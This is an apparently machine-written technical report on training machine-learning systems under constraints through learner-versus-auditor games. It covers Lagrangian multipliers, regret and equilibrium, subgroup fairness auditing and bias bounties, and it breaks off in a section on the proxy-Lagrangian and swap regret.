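# Learner-versus-auditor games: training AI systems under constraints that an adversary enforces

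## Constrained training as a game between a learner and an auditor

Developers usually train a machine-learning system to do well on a single score, such as the share of loan defaults it predicts correctly. Many systems must also meet a condition that the score doesn't measure, such as a cap on the gap between two groups' error rates or on the rate of harmful answers. Learner-versus-auditor games are a family of training methods for such cases. The learner is the system in training. The auditor is a second player, sometimes another neural network and sometimes a single line of arithmetic, that looks for violations and sets the learner's penalty for them. Researchers have built such games for fair classification, for defending image classifiers against doctored inputs, for reinforcement learning with safety limits, and for language models. These games share mathematics that dates to the 1950s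 and earlier, most of which can be written on one page.

The underlying problem is to find the model with the lowest error among all available models whose violation is at most b. Violation is whatever quantity the developers want to hold down, and b is the limit they set on it. The constraint is the requirement that violation not exceed b.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

The common shortcut is to add the violation to the error with a fixed weight c and minimise the sum with ordinary training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this wherever the limit is not negotiable, mainly because c determines how heavily violation counts relative to error but does not directly control how much violation remains after training.

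Sometimes no weight on the violation gives the right level. Suppose a model has one parameter x between 0 and π/2, its error is cos x, its violation is sin x, and the violation may not exceed a limit b strictly between 0 and 1. The best permissible choice is x = arcsin(b), which uses up the limit exactly. Every weight below 1 sends training to x = π/2, where the violation is largest, and every weight above 1 sends it to x = 0, where the error is largest. The curve of error against violation bulges away from the origin, so minimizing a weighted sum of the two can reach only its end points.

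Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes search. To train a network with at least half of its parameters switched off, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs, two to bracket the weight and five to narrow the range. In a second experiment, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then let the weight adjust during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of the 20 runs hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target, and each run took about 5% longer. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that works,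 so the experiment is evidence that searching for a fixed weight can be laborious but doesn't prove that fixed weights must fail on this task.

### The Lagrangian as a zero-sum game

The self-adjusting weight comes from a formula that the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange gave his name to:

L(model, λ) = error + λ · (violation − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose a learner picks the model to make L small, while an auditor picks the multiplier λ to make L large. Whatever one gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

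If the model's violation is below b, the bracket is negative, so the auditor does best with λ = 0 and the learner's loss is just its error. If the violation is above b, the auditor can make L as large as it likes by raising λ. A learner that must commit to a model before the auditor chooses λ therefore faces exactly the original problem, because the penalty for breaking the limit is unbounded. The linear programs of operations research can be read the same way. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (Abernethy, Lai and colleagues, 2018) describes them as a contest between a player who picks a point and a player who checks it for broken constraints.

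In practice the auditor is often one line of code. After each round it multiplies (violation − b) by a small step size and adds the result to λ, setting λ to zero if it would become negative. The multiplier λ therefore rises while the violation is above b and falls while it is below. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero.

In game theory, a player's best response is the optimal move against what the other player is currently doing. An approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small stated amount by switching. The learner's strategy can be a single model or a mixture, which randomly draws one of several trained models each time someone uses it. A mixture's error and constraint violation are the averages of its members' errors and violations, weighted by how likely each member is to be drawn.

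### Two models and one limit

A case with two models shows most of what can happen. Suppose the limit on violation is 0.15. Model A has error 0.10 and violation 0.30, and Model B has error 0.30 and violation 0.

A breaks the limit, so a developer who can use only one model must choose B, which has an error of 0.30. Mixing the two models gives a lower error. If the system uses A with probability p and B otherwise, its violation is 0.30p, which meets the limit as long as p is at most one half. Setting p to one half gives a violation of exactly 0.15 and an error of 0.20, the lowest of any mixture that meets the limit.

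In the game, the learner pays 0.10 + 0.15λ for A and 0.30 − 0.15λ for B.

| λ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Learner's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.225 | A |
| 2/3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | A, B or any mixture |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.150 | B |

The two costs cross at λ = 2/3. The learner plays only A below that value and only B above it. At 2/3 the learner is indifferent between them, so it can play each half the time without raising its cost. The violation then equals the limit, the bracket in L is zero, and the auditor cannot gain by moving λ in either direction, so the half-and-half mixture and λ = 2/3 are the equilibrium. A fixed penalty of 0.6 would produce A, and a fixed penalty of 0.7 would produce B. Even a developer who guessed 2/3 could not be sure which of the tied options the training run would return.

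The example also illustrates duality. If the learner moves first and can use only single models, it picks B and loses 0.30, because A would expose it to an unbounded penalty. If the auditor moves first, it picks λ = 2/3, which makes the smaller of the learner's two possible losses as large as possible, and the learner loses 0.20. Moving second therefore reduces the learner's loss by 0.10, a difference called the duality gap. The gap closes once the learner may use mixtures, because it can move first with an equal mixture of A and B and still lose only 0.20. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of moves makes no difference in any zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side, provided both players may randomise. The learner's loss in that case, here 0.20, is called the value of the game.

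Suppose λ is capped at 0.5, perhaps because someone feared that large penalties would destabilise training. The learner plays A, the auditor sets λ to 0.5, and neither can gain by changing its choice. This is an equilibrium, so the violation stays at 0.30, twice the limit, for as long as training continues. A cap of exactly 2/3 is also too low, because A and λ = 2/3 still form an equilibrium. The cap must be above 2/3 for the auditor to be able to make B a better choice than A for the learner.

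### Why average play approaches equilibrium

The players don't know the number 2/3 in advance and have to reach it by playing repeatedly. To do this, they need low regret. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all rounds than it would have done by always playing the single best move in hindsight. Freund and Schapire (1996) proved in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that if the players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Abernethy and colleagues trace the idea back to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s.

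The proof is short. Let the learner play models M₁ to M_T over T rounds and the auditor λ₁ to λ_T, with λ between zero and a ceiling. Write r_L and r_A for the two players' regrets divided by T. Let M̄ be the mixture that draws one of the T models with equal probability, and λ̄ the average multiplier. The definition of regret gives two inequalities about the average amount L̂ that the learner actually paid per round:

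- the auditor's best fixed λ against M₁, …, M_T would have earned at most L̂ + r_A;
- the learner's best fixed model against λ₁, …, λ_T would have cost at least L̂ − r_L.

Holding λ fixed and averaging over the learner's models gives exactly L(M̄, λ), because a mixture's error and violation are averages. Holding the model fixed and averaging over the multipliers gives L(M, λ̄), because L is a straight line in λ. Subtracting the second inequality from the first leaves

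max over λ of L(M̄, λ) − min over M of L(M, λ̄) ≤ r_L + r_A.

The payoff L(M̄, λ̄) lies between these two quantities. So the auditor cannot gain more than r_L + r_A by leaving λ̄, and the learner cannot gain more than that by leaving M̄, which is the definition of an approximate equilibrium. With exact regrets the last line is an equality, and *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) writes it that way, so r_L + r_A measures how close (M̄, λ̄) is to equilibrium.

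A learner can easily achieve low regret when its options are few enough to list. Freund and Schapire's learner keeps a weight on each of its n options and, after every round, shrinks each weight according to the loss that option would have brought. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret per round over T rounds is at most √(2 ln n / T) + ln n / T, whatever the opponent does. For a thousand options and ten thousand rounds, this bound is about 0.04. The opponent in their proof plays its best response to the learner's current mixture of options, so it has no regret.

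In one run of the two-model game, the multiplier λ starts at 0, the learner always plays its best response, and the auditor adds (violation − 0.15) to λ after each round. The learner plays A five times, raising λ in steps of 0.15 to 0.75. Because that is above 2/3, it then plays B, which lowers λ to 0.60, and the two models alternate from then on. After 105 rounds, the learner has played A 55 times and B 50 times. The mixture of the models from all 105 rounds has error 0.195 and violation 0.157, and the average λ is 0.657. The excess over the limit shrinks because λ is a running total of past excess, so if λ stays bounded as the rounds accumulate, the average excess must go to zero. But the model at round 105 is A, which has a violation of 0.30. The guarantee covers the mixture, not the last iterate, which is the single model that exists when training stops and can keep cycling above and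 below the limit.

With methods that extrapolate from the latest round, the distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Tsuchiya proves that no faster rate can be guaranteed in general when players do not randomise their learning rules. For any such pair of rules, there is a game with m and n options in which the averages after T rounds are at least log₂(min(m, n))/(24T) from equilibrium, once T is at least log₂(min(m, n)). Abernethy and colleagues get much faster convergence when the payoff curves strongly in both players' choices. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so their fastest result does not apply to it directly.

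### What the theorem needs

The step in the proof that replaces T models by M̄ depends on mixtures. For convex problems, one can average the models' parameters to get a single model that is at least as good, but this does not work for neural networks. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) illustrate a problem with two parameters in which the learner's best choice for every multiplier is a corner of the permitted rectangle, and all four corners violate a constraint. No single model is an equilibrium in this problem, so a method that looks for one has no equilibrium to converge to. The paper also proves that a mixture of m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, which is why two sufficed above.

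The problem must also have a solution, and the multiplier's ceiling must be high enough for the auditor to enforce the constraint. If A were the only model, the multiplier would climb to its ceiling and stay there, and training would return A even though it violates the constraint. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which calls the two players "Learner" and "Auditor", rules out this case by including classifiers that give everyone the same answer. These treat all groups alike, although they are useless as predictors.

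In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) show that if the auditor's penalty per unit of excess has a ceiling of B, an equilibrium accurate to within ν exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B on the training data. This is because the auditor could impose a penalty of Bδ for an excess of δ, and the learner would accept that only if exceeding the limit reduced its error by as much, which can be at most 1. Keeping the excess to 0.01 under this bound requires a ceiling of about 100, and the number of rounds in their guarantee grows with the square of the ceiling.

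Cotter and colleagues' bound is tighter when some model meets the limit with room to spare. In the two-model game, B has a margin of 0.15 and the errors span 0.20. At an equilibrium accurate to within 0.01, the average multiplier is at most (0.20 + 0.01)/0.15 = 1.4. With a multiplier ceiling of 2, the excess over the limit is at most 0.01/(2 − 1.4), or about 0.017. Developers who know of one safe but mediocre model can therefore calculate a sufficient ceiling before training.

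Low regret for the learner is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the proofs usually assume the learner has an oracle, a subroutine that finds the best model, or nearly the best, for any given λ. If the oracle is always off by up to ρ, the guarantee in Cotter and colleagues is off by ρ as well, however many rounds the players complete. No known procedure gives such an oracle for large neural networks, so developers use gradient descent instead. Finding an equilibrium may also take a lot of computation in the game described in the forum post *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, which sets out an idea of Jessica Taylor's. In that game, an adversary shifts the test examples towards whatever the current model gets wrong. Under convexity, there is always a model that is still the best choice after the adversary has responded to it, but since the game need not be zero-sum,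 some other model may have a lower loss.

Finally, the auditor has to be able to find violations. With one constraint and plenty of data, it can do this by counting. Kearns and colleagues prove that when the constraint covers a very large number of subgroups, finding the worst-treated one is computationally hard in the worst case. In the theorem, a missed violation counts as regret for the auditor. Suppose the auditor's test gives 0.10 for model A when the true figure is 0.30. The multiplier then stays at zero, and the learner plays A forever. With a ceiling of 2, an auditor that knew the true figure would have earned 0.30 more in every round, so the auditor's regret in the true game never shrinks, even though its regret is zero when calculated from its own readings.

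### Obeying the constraint and satisfying the auditor

That last case contains two games, one over the true violation and one over the violation the auditor measures. The players always play the second, so the theorem applies to that one. In this report, evasion means that the learner satisfies the auditor used in training but still violates the constraint by an independent measure. The term does not imply intent. A learner that minimises L drifts towards models with low error and low measured violation, and some of those may have a low measured violation only because the auditor fails to detect the true one.

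In an example from Kearns and colleagues, a population is split evenly by race, black or white, and by gender, and a classifier approves exactly the black men and the white women. It refuses every black woman and every white man, but an auditor that compares only men with women, or only black with white applicants, finds a 50% approval rate in each group.

The gap can also arise within the training procedure. Many constraints count things, such as the number of approvals, and counts have no useful gradient, so developers often replace them with smooth approximations. Cotter and colleagues point out that if both players use the approximation, the equilibrium satisfies the approximation but may break the actual rule. A model can also meet the limit on its training examples and exceed it on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own position but reply that fixed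 penalties do no better.

Adding a third model to the earlier example shows how the game can strongly favour evasion. Model C has error 0.12 and a true violation of 0.25, but the auditor's test measures its violation as 0. The learner therefore stops using B. The new equilibrium mixes A and C equally at λ = 1/15, with an error of 0.11 and a measured violation of 0.15, exactly at the limit. The true violation is 0.275. Both players can still have vanishing regret, and the theorem still holds. To the developers, this run looks better than the one that obeyed the constraint, because the error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.11 and the auditor needs only a tenth of the penalty to hold the limit.

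## Auditors that search over many subgroups in fair classification

Kearns and colleagues call violations "fairness gerrymandering" when they cancel out within each group on the auditor's list, as they do for the classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women. Changing the measure of fairness may not expose the problem. If the true labels are random and unrelated to race and gender, the classifier also has the same false positive rate (the share of people with a negative true label whom it approves) for men and women, and for black and white people.

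Their remedy is an auditor that, in each round, searches a very large family of subgroups for the one that the learner treats worst and penalises the learner for it. A wider search leaves fewer subgroups where a violation can go unmeasured, but it is much harder to carry out.

### The subgroup constraint

The family cannot contain every possible set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set it misclassified and would violate the constraint. Kearns and colleagues therefore admit only groups defined by a simple rule on protected attributes, such as race or age. The rule may be a conjunction ("black and female") or a linear threshold, which selects everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cutoff.

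For every subgroup g in the family, the constraint on false positive rates is

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ.

Here α(g) is the share of the population that belongs to g and has a negative true label, β(g) is the gap between the false positive rate in g and the overall rate, and γ is the limit. For approval rates, α(g) is the group's share of the population. In the gerrymandered example, black women are a quarter of the population and have an approval rate of zero, compared with 50% overall, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The violation for women as a whole is zero.

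Multiplying by group size limits sampling noise. In a sample of 10,000 people, the approval rate of a group of 100 has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, but the standard error of the product is at most about 0.0005. However, the multiplication also weakens protection for small groups. With γ = 0.005, a group with α = 0.01 can have a false positive rate 50 percentage points above the average without breaking the constraint, so this would not count as evasion by the learner.

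Kearns and colleagues call this task the Fair ERM problem, after empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of choosing the model with the lowest error on the training data. The goal is to find the lowest-error mixture of classifiers that keeps α(g) · β(g) at or below γ for every g in the family. The family may be infinite, but on a fixed dataset many of its rules select the same people. For n examples, the number of distinct groups grows no faster than n to the power of the family's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. The game is therefore finite, and its value doesn't depend on who moves first.

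### One round of the game

Each subgroup has two multipliers, one for a false positive rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. The sum of all the multipliers may not exceed a cap, C. The auditor's best response is to set every multiplier to zero if no subgroup exceeds the limit, and otherwise to put all of C on the subgroup with the largest violation.

To find that subgroup, the auditor looks only at people with a negative true label. The learner's current mixture gives each person some probability of a false positive. The auditor trains a classifier to select, from the protected attributes alone, the people whose probability is above average, and these people form the candidate subgroup. It then repeats the search for people below the average and keeps the worse of the two groups. Both searches are cost-sensitive classification problems, in which each example has its own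 penalty for each possible prediction.

The auditor's choice changes the weight of each false positive in the learner's training objective. Suppose an ordinary mistake has weight 1, and the auditor has put the full penalty C on a subgroup whose false positive rate is too high. If that subgroup contains a share p of all people with negative labels, a false positive inside it now has weight 1 + C(1 − p), and one outside it has weight 1 − Cp. With C = 10 and p = 0.1, these weights are 10 and 0. With p = 0.2 they are 9 and −1, so the learner gains by giving false positives to people outside the subgroup. This happens because the constraint limits the gap between false positive rates, which the learner can narrow by raising everyone else's rate as well as by lowering the subgroup's. The learner trains a new classifier with these weights and adds it to the mixture, and the auditor searches again.

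### The guarantee and the two algorithms

Kearns and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium accurate to within ν, the mixture's error is at most 2ν above the lowest error the constraint allows, and the violation on any subgroup is at most γ + (1 + 2ν)/C. The second bound has the same form as the one Agarwal and colleagues proved for a list of constraints, but it covers every subgroup in the family without either player listing them.

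The version of the algorithm with a guaranteed speed uses a rule called follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round the learner adds up the losses from all earlier rounds, adds random noise, and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The noise keeps the learner's regret low, and the auditor plays its best response, so the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues set C to 1/ν and the number of rounds to 4√n · ln(2/δ)/ν⁴, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For 1,994 examples, ν = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, holding the excess violation to about 0.01 takes about 66 billion rounds. Each round also takes a lot of computation, because the learner's strategy is a distribution too large to write down and the algorithm approximates it by training many classifiers with fresh noise. The number of classifiers needed per round rises with the number of rounds.

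The second version uses fictitious play, a procedure from 1949 in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past plays. It is deterministic and needs far less computation per round than the first version. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games, but no known result guarantees that it does so in a reasonable number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues used fictitious play in their experiments, not the version with the polynomial-time guarantee. Both versions assume that each player has an oracle for its classification problem.

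### Why the auditor's search is hard

With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 complete combinations. The main difficulty is finding the worst group without checking all of them. Data is a smaller obstacle, since the sample needed to estimate all the rates accurately grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and must find a rule that predicts the labels somewhat better than a coin flip, whenever the family contains such a rule. It must do this without any assumptions about where the labels came from. In auditing, the labels are the classifier's decisions. If the classifier approves half of all people and a group has violation v, then a rule that predicts one decision for the group's members and the opposite decision for everyone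 else is right with probability 0.5 + 2v. In the gerrymandered example, the rule "refuse black women and approve everyone else" is correct for three quarters of the population, which is 0.5 + 2 × 0.125. Any auditor that finds violations can therefore find predictive rules, and the reverse also holds.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case for conjunctions and for linear thresholds, so auditing is too. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that auditing remains hard even when the attributes are independent and follow a bell curve, and each subgroup consists of the people on one side of a plane through the origin, which is exactly half the population. No auditor that runs in polynomial time can guarantee to find a subgroup with 1%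 of the worst violation, or even with 1/d² of it, as the number of attributes d grows. Hsu and colleagues had proved this in 2024 for planes that need not pass through the origin.

The proof assumes that it is hard to solve Learning With Errors, the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations, all built on one secret vector, from pure noise. Huang and Juba turn the equations into yes-or-no decisions. The approval rates differ clearly between the two sides of the plane that the secret vector defines, but the decisions look like coin flips to an auditor that cannot solve Learning With Errors.

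These results describe what happens as the number of attributes grows, so they don't show that an auditor will fail on a given dataset with 18 attributes. The equivalence also holds separately for each distribution of data, so wherever ordinary learning methods can predict a classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, the same methods can audit it. A classifier trained in the usual way is unlikely to contain a bias constructed like a cryptographic secret. However, the game favours classifiers with low error and no detected violation, which can include those whose violations the auditor's search method tends to miss.

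### A short list of groups

Developers can avoid the search by naming a few groups in advance, as Agarwal and colleagues do. Their auditor keeps a multiplier for each constraint. After each round, it scales each multiplier up or down exponentially according to that round's violation, keeping the total below a cap, B. The learner again solves a cost-sensitive classification problem. When the constraints require equal approval rates across k groups, the game reaches an equilibrium accurate to within ν after at most 16B² ln(2k + 1)/ν² rounds.

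Because of the logarithm, the bound on the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of groups. Going from 2 groups to 262,144 raises it by a factor of about eight. But with that many groups, the auditor would have to update more than half a million multipliers in every round. The search in Kearns and colleagues' game replaces these updates.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 records, setting aside a quarter of each for testing. On the test data, the method matched or beat three earlier methods, within statistical uncertainty. Closing most of the gap between groups reduced accuracy only slightly, except on a Dutch census dataset. The tests measured gaps only for the groups on the auditor's list, so they don't show whether fairness to those groups extends to their subgroups.

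### Subgroups on real data

Kearns and colleagues first tried their game on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 communities in the United States. The task is to predict which communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a classifier that always predicts "no" is wrong 30% of the time. The learner used a linear threshold over 122 features, and the auditor searched linear thresholds over 18 of them, mostly measures of racial composition and of income by race. They used linear regression in place of both oracles.

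Error and violation swung widely at first, but most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues varied γ and obtained classifiers ranging from an error of about 0.12 with a violation of 0.025 to an error of about 0.21 with no violation that the auditor could find.

The auditor's low readings are an experimental finding that the theorem does little to explain. The experiment used C = 10, which allows an excess violation of at least 0.1, four times the violation at the least constrained end of the range. The bound that Cotter and colleagues derived from a known safe model also helps little, because the safe model here is a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, and its margin is only γ. With γ = 0.005, the bound requires a cap above (0.30 − 0.12)/0.005 = 36, and the experiment's cap was 10.

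Later the same year, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) reported a larger set of experiments in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, running the game on four datasets. For comparison, they trained other classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that equalised false positive rates only for groups defined by one attribute at a time. They then ran the subgroup auditor on both kinds of classifier.

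| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Convergence of the subgroup game | Subgroup violation after single-attribute training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Within thousands of rounds | Much higher than after subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Within thousands of rounds | About the same |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | None after about 180,000 rounds | Considerably higher |
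| Student | 396 | 5 | Weaker | Higher, with no steady link to single-attribute fairness |

On Communities and Crime, subgroup training cut the violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup with α = 0.1, this means cutting the gap in false positive rates from 26 points to less than 5. On the Student data, subgroup training removed all the violation that the auditor could detect and raised error by 2 points. Single-attribute training got the violation no lower than 0.002 and raised error by more than 3 points.

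Fairness gerrymandering thus arises in ordinary training, even when no one intends it. Law School was the exception. It has only four protected attributes, but having few attributes does not by itself prevent gerrymandering, since Adult has three and still showed a large difference. Training on single attributes usually lowered the subgroup violation, but by less than training on subgroups did. Although training did not converge on Adult, it still produced many classifiers with different balances of error and violation, and a developer could choose among them.

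All these figures are lower bounds on the true violation, because the auditor uses linear regression and may miss the worst subgroup. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on Communities and Crime by reducing the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and of black residents, so that they could test all 400 subgroups on a grid in each round. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had a violation above 0.02, and the largest was 0.028. False positives were at first concentrated in mostly white communities, then in mostly black ones by round 7, and in mostly white ones again by round 13. By round 1,301 the largest violation on the grid was below 0.0028.

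In this case, satisfying the heuristic auditor meant obeying the constraint. The check is reassuring for two attributes, where a search is easiest, but it doesn't show that the same holds for 18. The study also measured everything on the training data.

### Small groups and chance findings

Fairness measured on the training data is least reliable for small subgroups, which recent work has focused on. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness only on sufficiently large sets of people and on groups defined by a single attribute, because treating a handful of training examples equally does not guarantee equal treatment in the wider population. In its experiments, its method outperformed others by the most when there were many attributes and most subgroups were tiny.

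An auditor that tests subgroups one at a time risks the opposite error, reporting violations that don't exist. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit of 1,024 subgroups would flag about 51 of them even if the classifier treated everyone alike. The procedure in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) computes a separate p-value for each subgroup and lets the auditor choose how large a disparity must be before it is flagged. In a training game, false alarms would make the learner give up accuracy to close gaps that were only noise.

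The auditor in the game sees every decision that the classifier makes on the training data, but an outside auditor has less information. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the auditor must estimate the violation by sending the model's owner a series of queries. The measure is signed, so it shows whether the model favours or disadvantages a group. The owner may also change the model after the audit. According to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), auditing approval rates in that setting can take more samples than learning or reconstructing the model, at least when the set of possible models is finite.

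### Equal rates and lower errors

Even a perfect auditor enforces only the constraint it is given, and the negative weights in the subgroup game point to a weakness in constraints that require equality. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) observe that equalising error rates will usually mean artificially raising at least one group's error without benefiting any other group. They propose minimising the error of the worst-off group, then minimising that of the second worst-off group among the models that achieve this, and so on.

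Their training method is also a game between a learner and a player that enforces constraints. To make the problem convex, they limit the total error of every set of k groups, which produces exponentially many constraints. The enforcing player can still find the most violated constraint quickly, because the set with the largest total error consists of the k groups with the largest errors. The subgroup search is therefore hard because the auditor has no list of groups to sort, not because there are so many constraints.

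Small measurement errors can have large effects under this approach. Diana and colleagues describe two classifiers, one with errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups and the other with just over 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An exact procedure must choose the first. If the auditor overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error even slightly, an even mixture of the two becomes acceptable. The second-highest error then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the lowest rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues designed their definition of approximate fairness to tolerate such shifts.

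Another alternative is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced at about the same time as the subgroup game. A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance, about 30% turn out to be positive. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every subgroup of a large family. As in the subgroup game, the training algorithm runs in polynomial time if it has an agnostic learner to search for subgroups, but that search is still hard in the worst case. Multicalibration largely avoids the conflict with accuracy, however, because the best possible predictor is calibrated on every subgroup, even though it can violate equal false positive rates.

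### People as auditors

People can also search for subgroups themselves. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter held a similar contest in 2021 for biases in its image-cropping system. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) turns this idea into a training procedure with guarantees. Anyone may submit a subgroup together with a model that does better on it than the current model. Requiring a better model rules out complaints about groups on which no improvement is possible, such as photographs of covered faces in a face recognition task.

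The organisers check each submission on held-out data by multiplying the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error. They accept the submission if the product is at least three quarters of a chosen threshold ε. The system then uses the submitted model for members of that group and the old model for everyone else. With high probability, each accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε of them, or 200 if ε is 0.01. The organisers can therefore limit the total prize money in advance.

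Groups may overlap, so a new update can undo an earlier one. After each update, the algorithm compares the new system's error on every previously accepted group with the errors of all earlier versions. If an earlier version was clearly better for a group, the algorithm goes back to using that version for the group's members. Once a group is accepted, its error never rises by more than a small tolerance, which is larger for smaller groups. The algorithm uses no multiplier and doesn't have to increase any group's error to make the rates match.

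Globus-Harris and colleagues simulated the procedure on US census data from four states, using 11 demographic groups and a deliberately crude initial model. Once a group's submission was accepted, that group's test error did not rise. The error for groups still waiting for a submission could rise, and in Oregon it rose markedly for Native Americans when the system adopted models for young and middle-aged people. The order of submissions affected which ones passed the check. For one task in New York, the overall error differed by only 0.0004 between two orders, but the error for black residents differed by 0.065.

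The same procedure works with an algorithm in place of the participants. In a test on 13 states, an automated search over complex subgroups found nothing more to improve after two to five rounds. The resulting models' average error on the 11 demographic groups was 0.018 higher than when the groups were submitted by name.

The held-out data can be reused for a very large number of submissions, because participants learn only whether each submission passed, and few pass. But for a million submissions, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formal bound requires about 1.1 million held-out examples, while the largest simulation had about 39,000.

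When the process stops, either the model is close to the best possible or no participant has shown that it isn't. The second outcome depends on the participants' skill, much as the guarantee for the subgroup game depends on the auditor's oracle. The procedure also cannot detect faults in the data. If the organisers sampled a group badly, the model can look accurate on the held-out examples and fail on the real population. If they never recorded the features that matter for a group, no submission can lower that group's error. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that when a group's error stays high despite many attempts, it is a sign that the group needs better data.

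## Auditors with their own loss function and their own data

In the games described so far, the learner and the auditor score a model with the same formula on the same data. This simplifies the proofs, but the learner may then satisfy only a smooth approximation of the constraint, or satisfy it only on the training examples. In 2018, Andrew Cotter, a researcher at Google, and several co-authors changed the auditor to address both problems. Their auditor scores the model by the true count while the learner trains on a smooth substitute, and the auditor can also use a separate dataset.

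### A smooth substitute for the learner only

Suppose a classifier gives each applicant a score and approves everyone who scores zero or more, and a constraint caps the approval rate at 30%. A tiny change in the classifier's parameters shifts every score a little but usually moves none across zero, so the approval rate stays the same. The gradient of the approval rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to lower the rate.

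A common substitute is the hinge, which counts each applicant as max(0, 1 + score) instead of 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The hinge is never below the true count but can be far above it. If four applicants score −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the classifier approves 25% of them, which is within the cap, but the hinge averages 0.75. An auditor that used the hinge would keep raising the penalty on a classifier that already obeys the constraint.

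Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the learner needs the substitute. The learner has to find out how the violation changes with the parameters, which takes a gradient. The auditor only has to find out how large the violation is, and for that it can count. They call the resulting pair of formulas the proxy-Lagrangian. The auditor divides a total weight of 1 between the error, which gets w₀, and the m constraints, which get w₁ to w_m. If "excess" stands for violation minus its limit, then

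- the learner minimises w₀ · error + Σ wᵢ · (smooth excess on constraint i);
- the auditor maximises Σ wᵢ · (true excess on constraint i).

The ratio wᵢ/w₀ corresponds to the multiplier λ in the original game. When a model meets every constraint with room to spare, the auditor gets its highest payoff, zero, by putting all the weight on the error.

This game is not zero-sum, because a single move can leave both players worse off. With the four applicants above, the true excess is −0.05 and the smooth excess is 0.45. Suppose the classifier's error is 0.25 and the auditor moves a weight of 0.1 from the error to the constraint. The auditor's payoff falls by 0.005 and the learner's loss rises by 0.02. The earlier convergence proof does not apply here, because it subtracts one player's inequality from the other's, which works only if both inequalities involve the same payoff. No known algorithm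 efficiently finds an ordinary equilibrium in every non-zero-sum game, even when each player has a finite number of options.

### Why the auditor needs low swap regret

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares a player's record with the best single fixed move. Swap regret compares it with the best set of replacements of the form "every time you played X, play Y instead", with a separate Y for each X. The difference matters once there are two constraints. Suppose the players alternate between these two rounds:

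| Round | Auditor's choice | True excess on constraint 1 | True excess on constraint 2 | Auditor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | All weight on the error | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Even | All weight on constraint 2 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |

The auditor earns 0.10 per round on average. Always penalising constraint 1 would have earned −0.05, always penalising constraint 2 would have earned 0.05, and never penalising anything would have earned 0. The auditor therefore has no external regret. But if it had penalised constraint 1 whenever it put all the weight on the error, it would have earned 0.15, so its swap regret is 0.05 per round.

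That missed opportunity affects the final system because Cotter and colleagues' method outputs a mixture that draws each round's model with probability proportional to w₀ in that round. The mixture therefore rarely draws models from rounds with almost all the weight on the constraints, when the learner trained with little regard for error. In the example, the mixture contains only the model from the odd rounds, which exceeds the limit on constraint 1 by 0.10.

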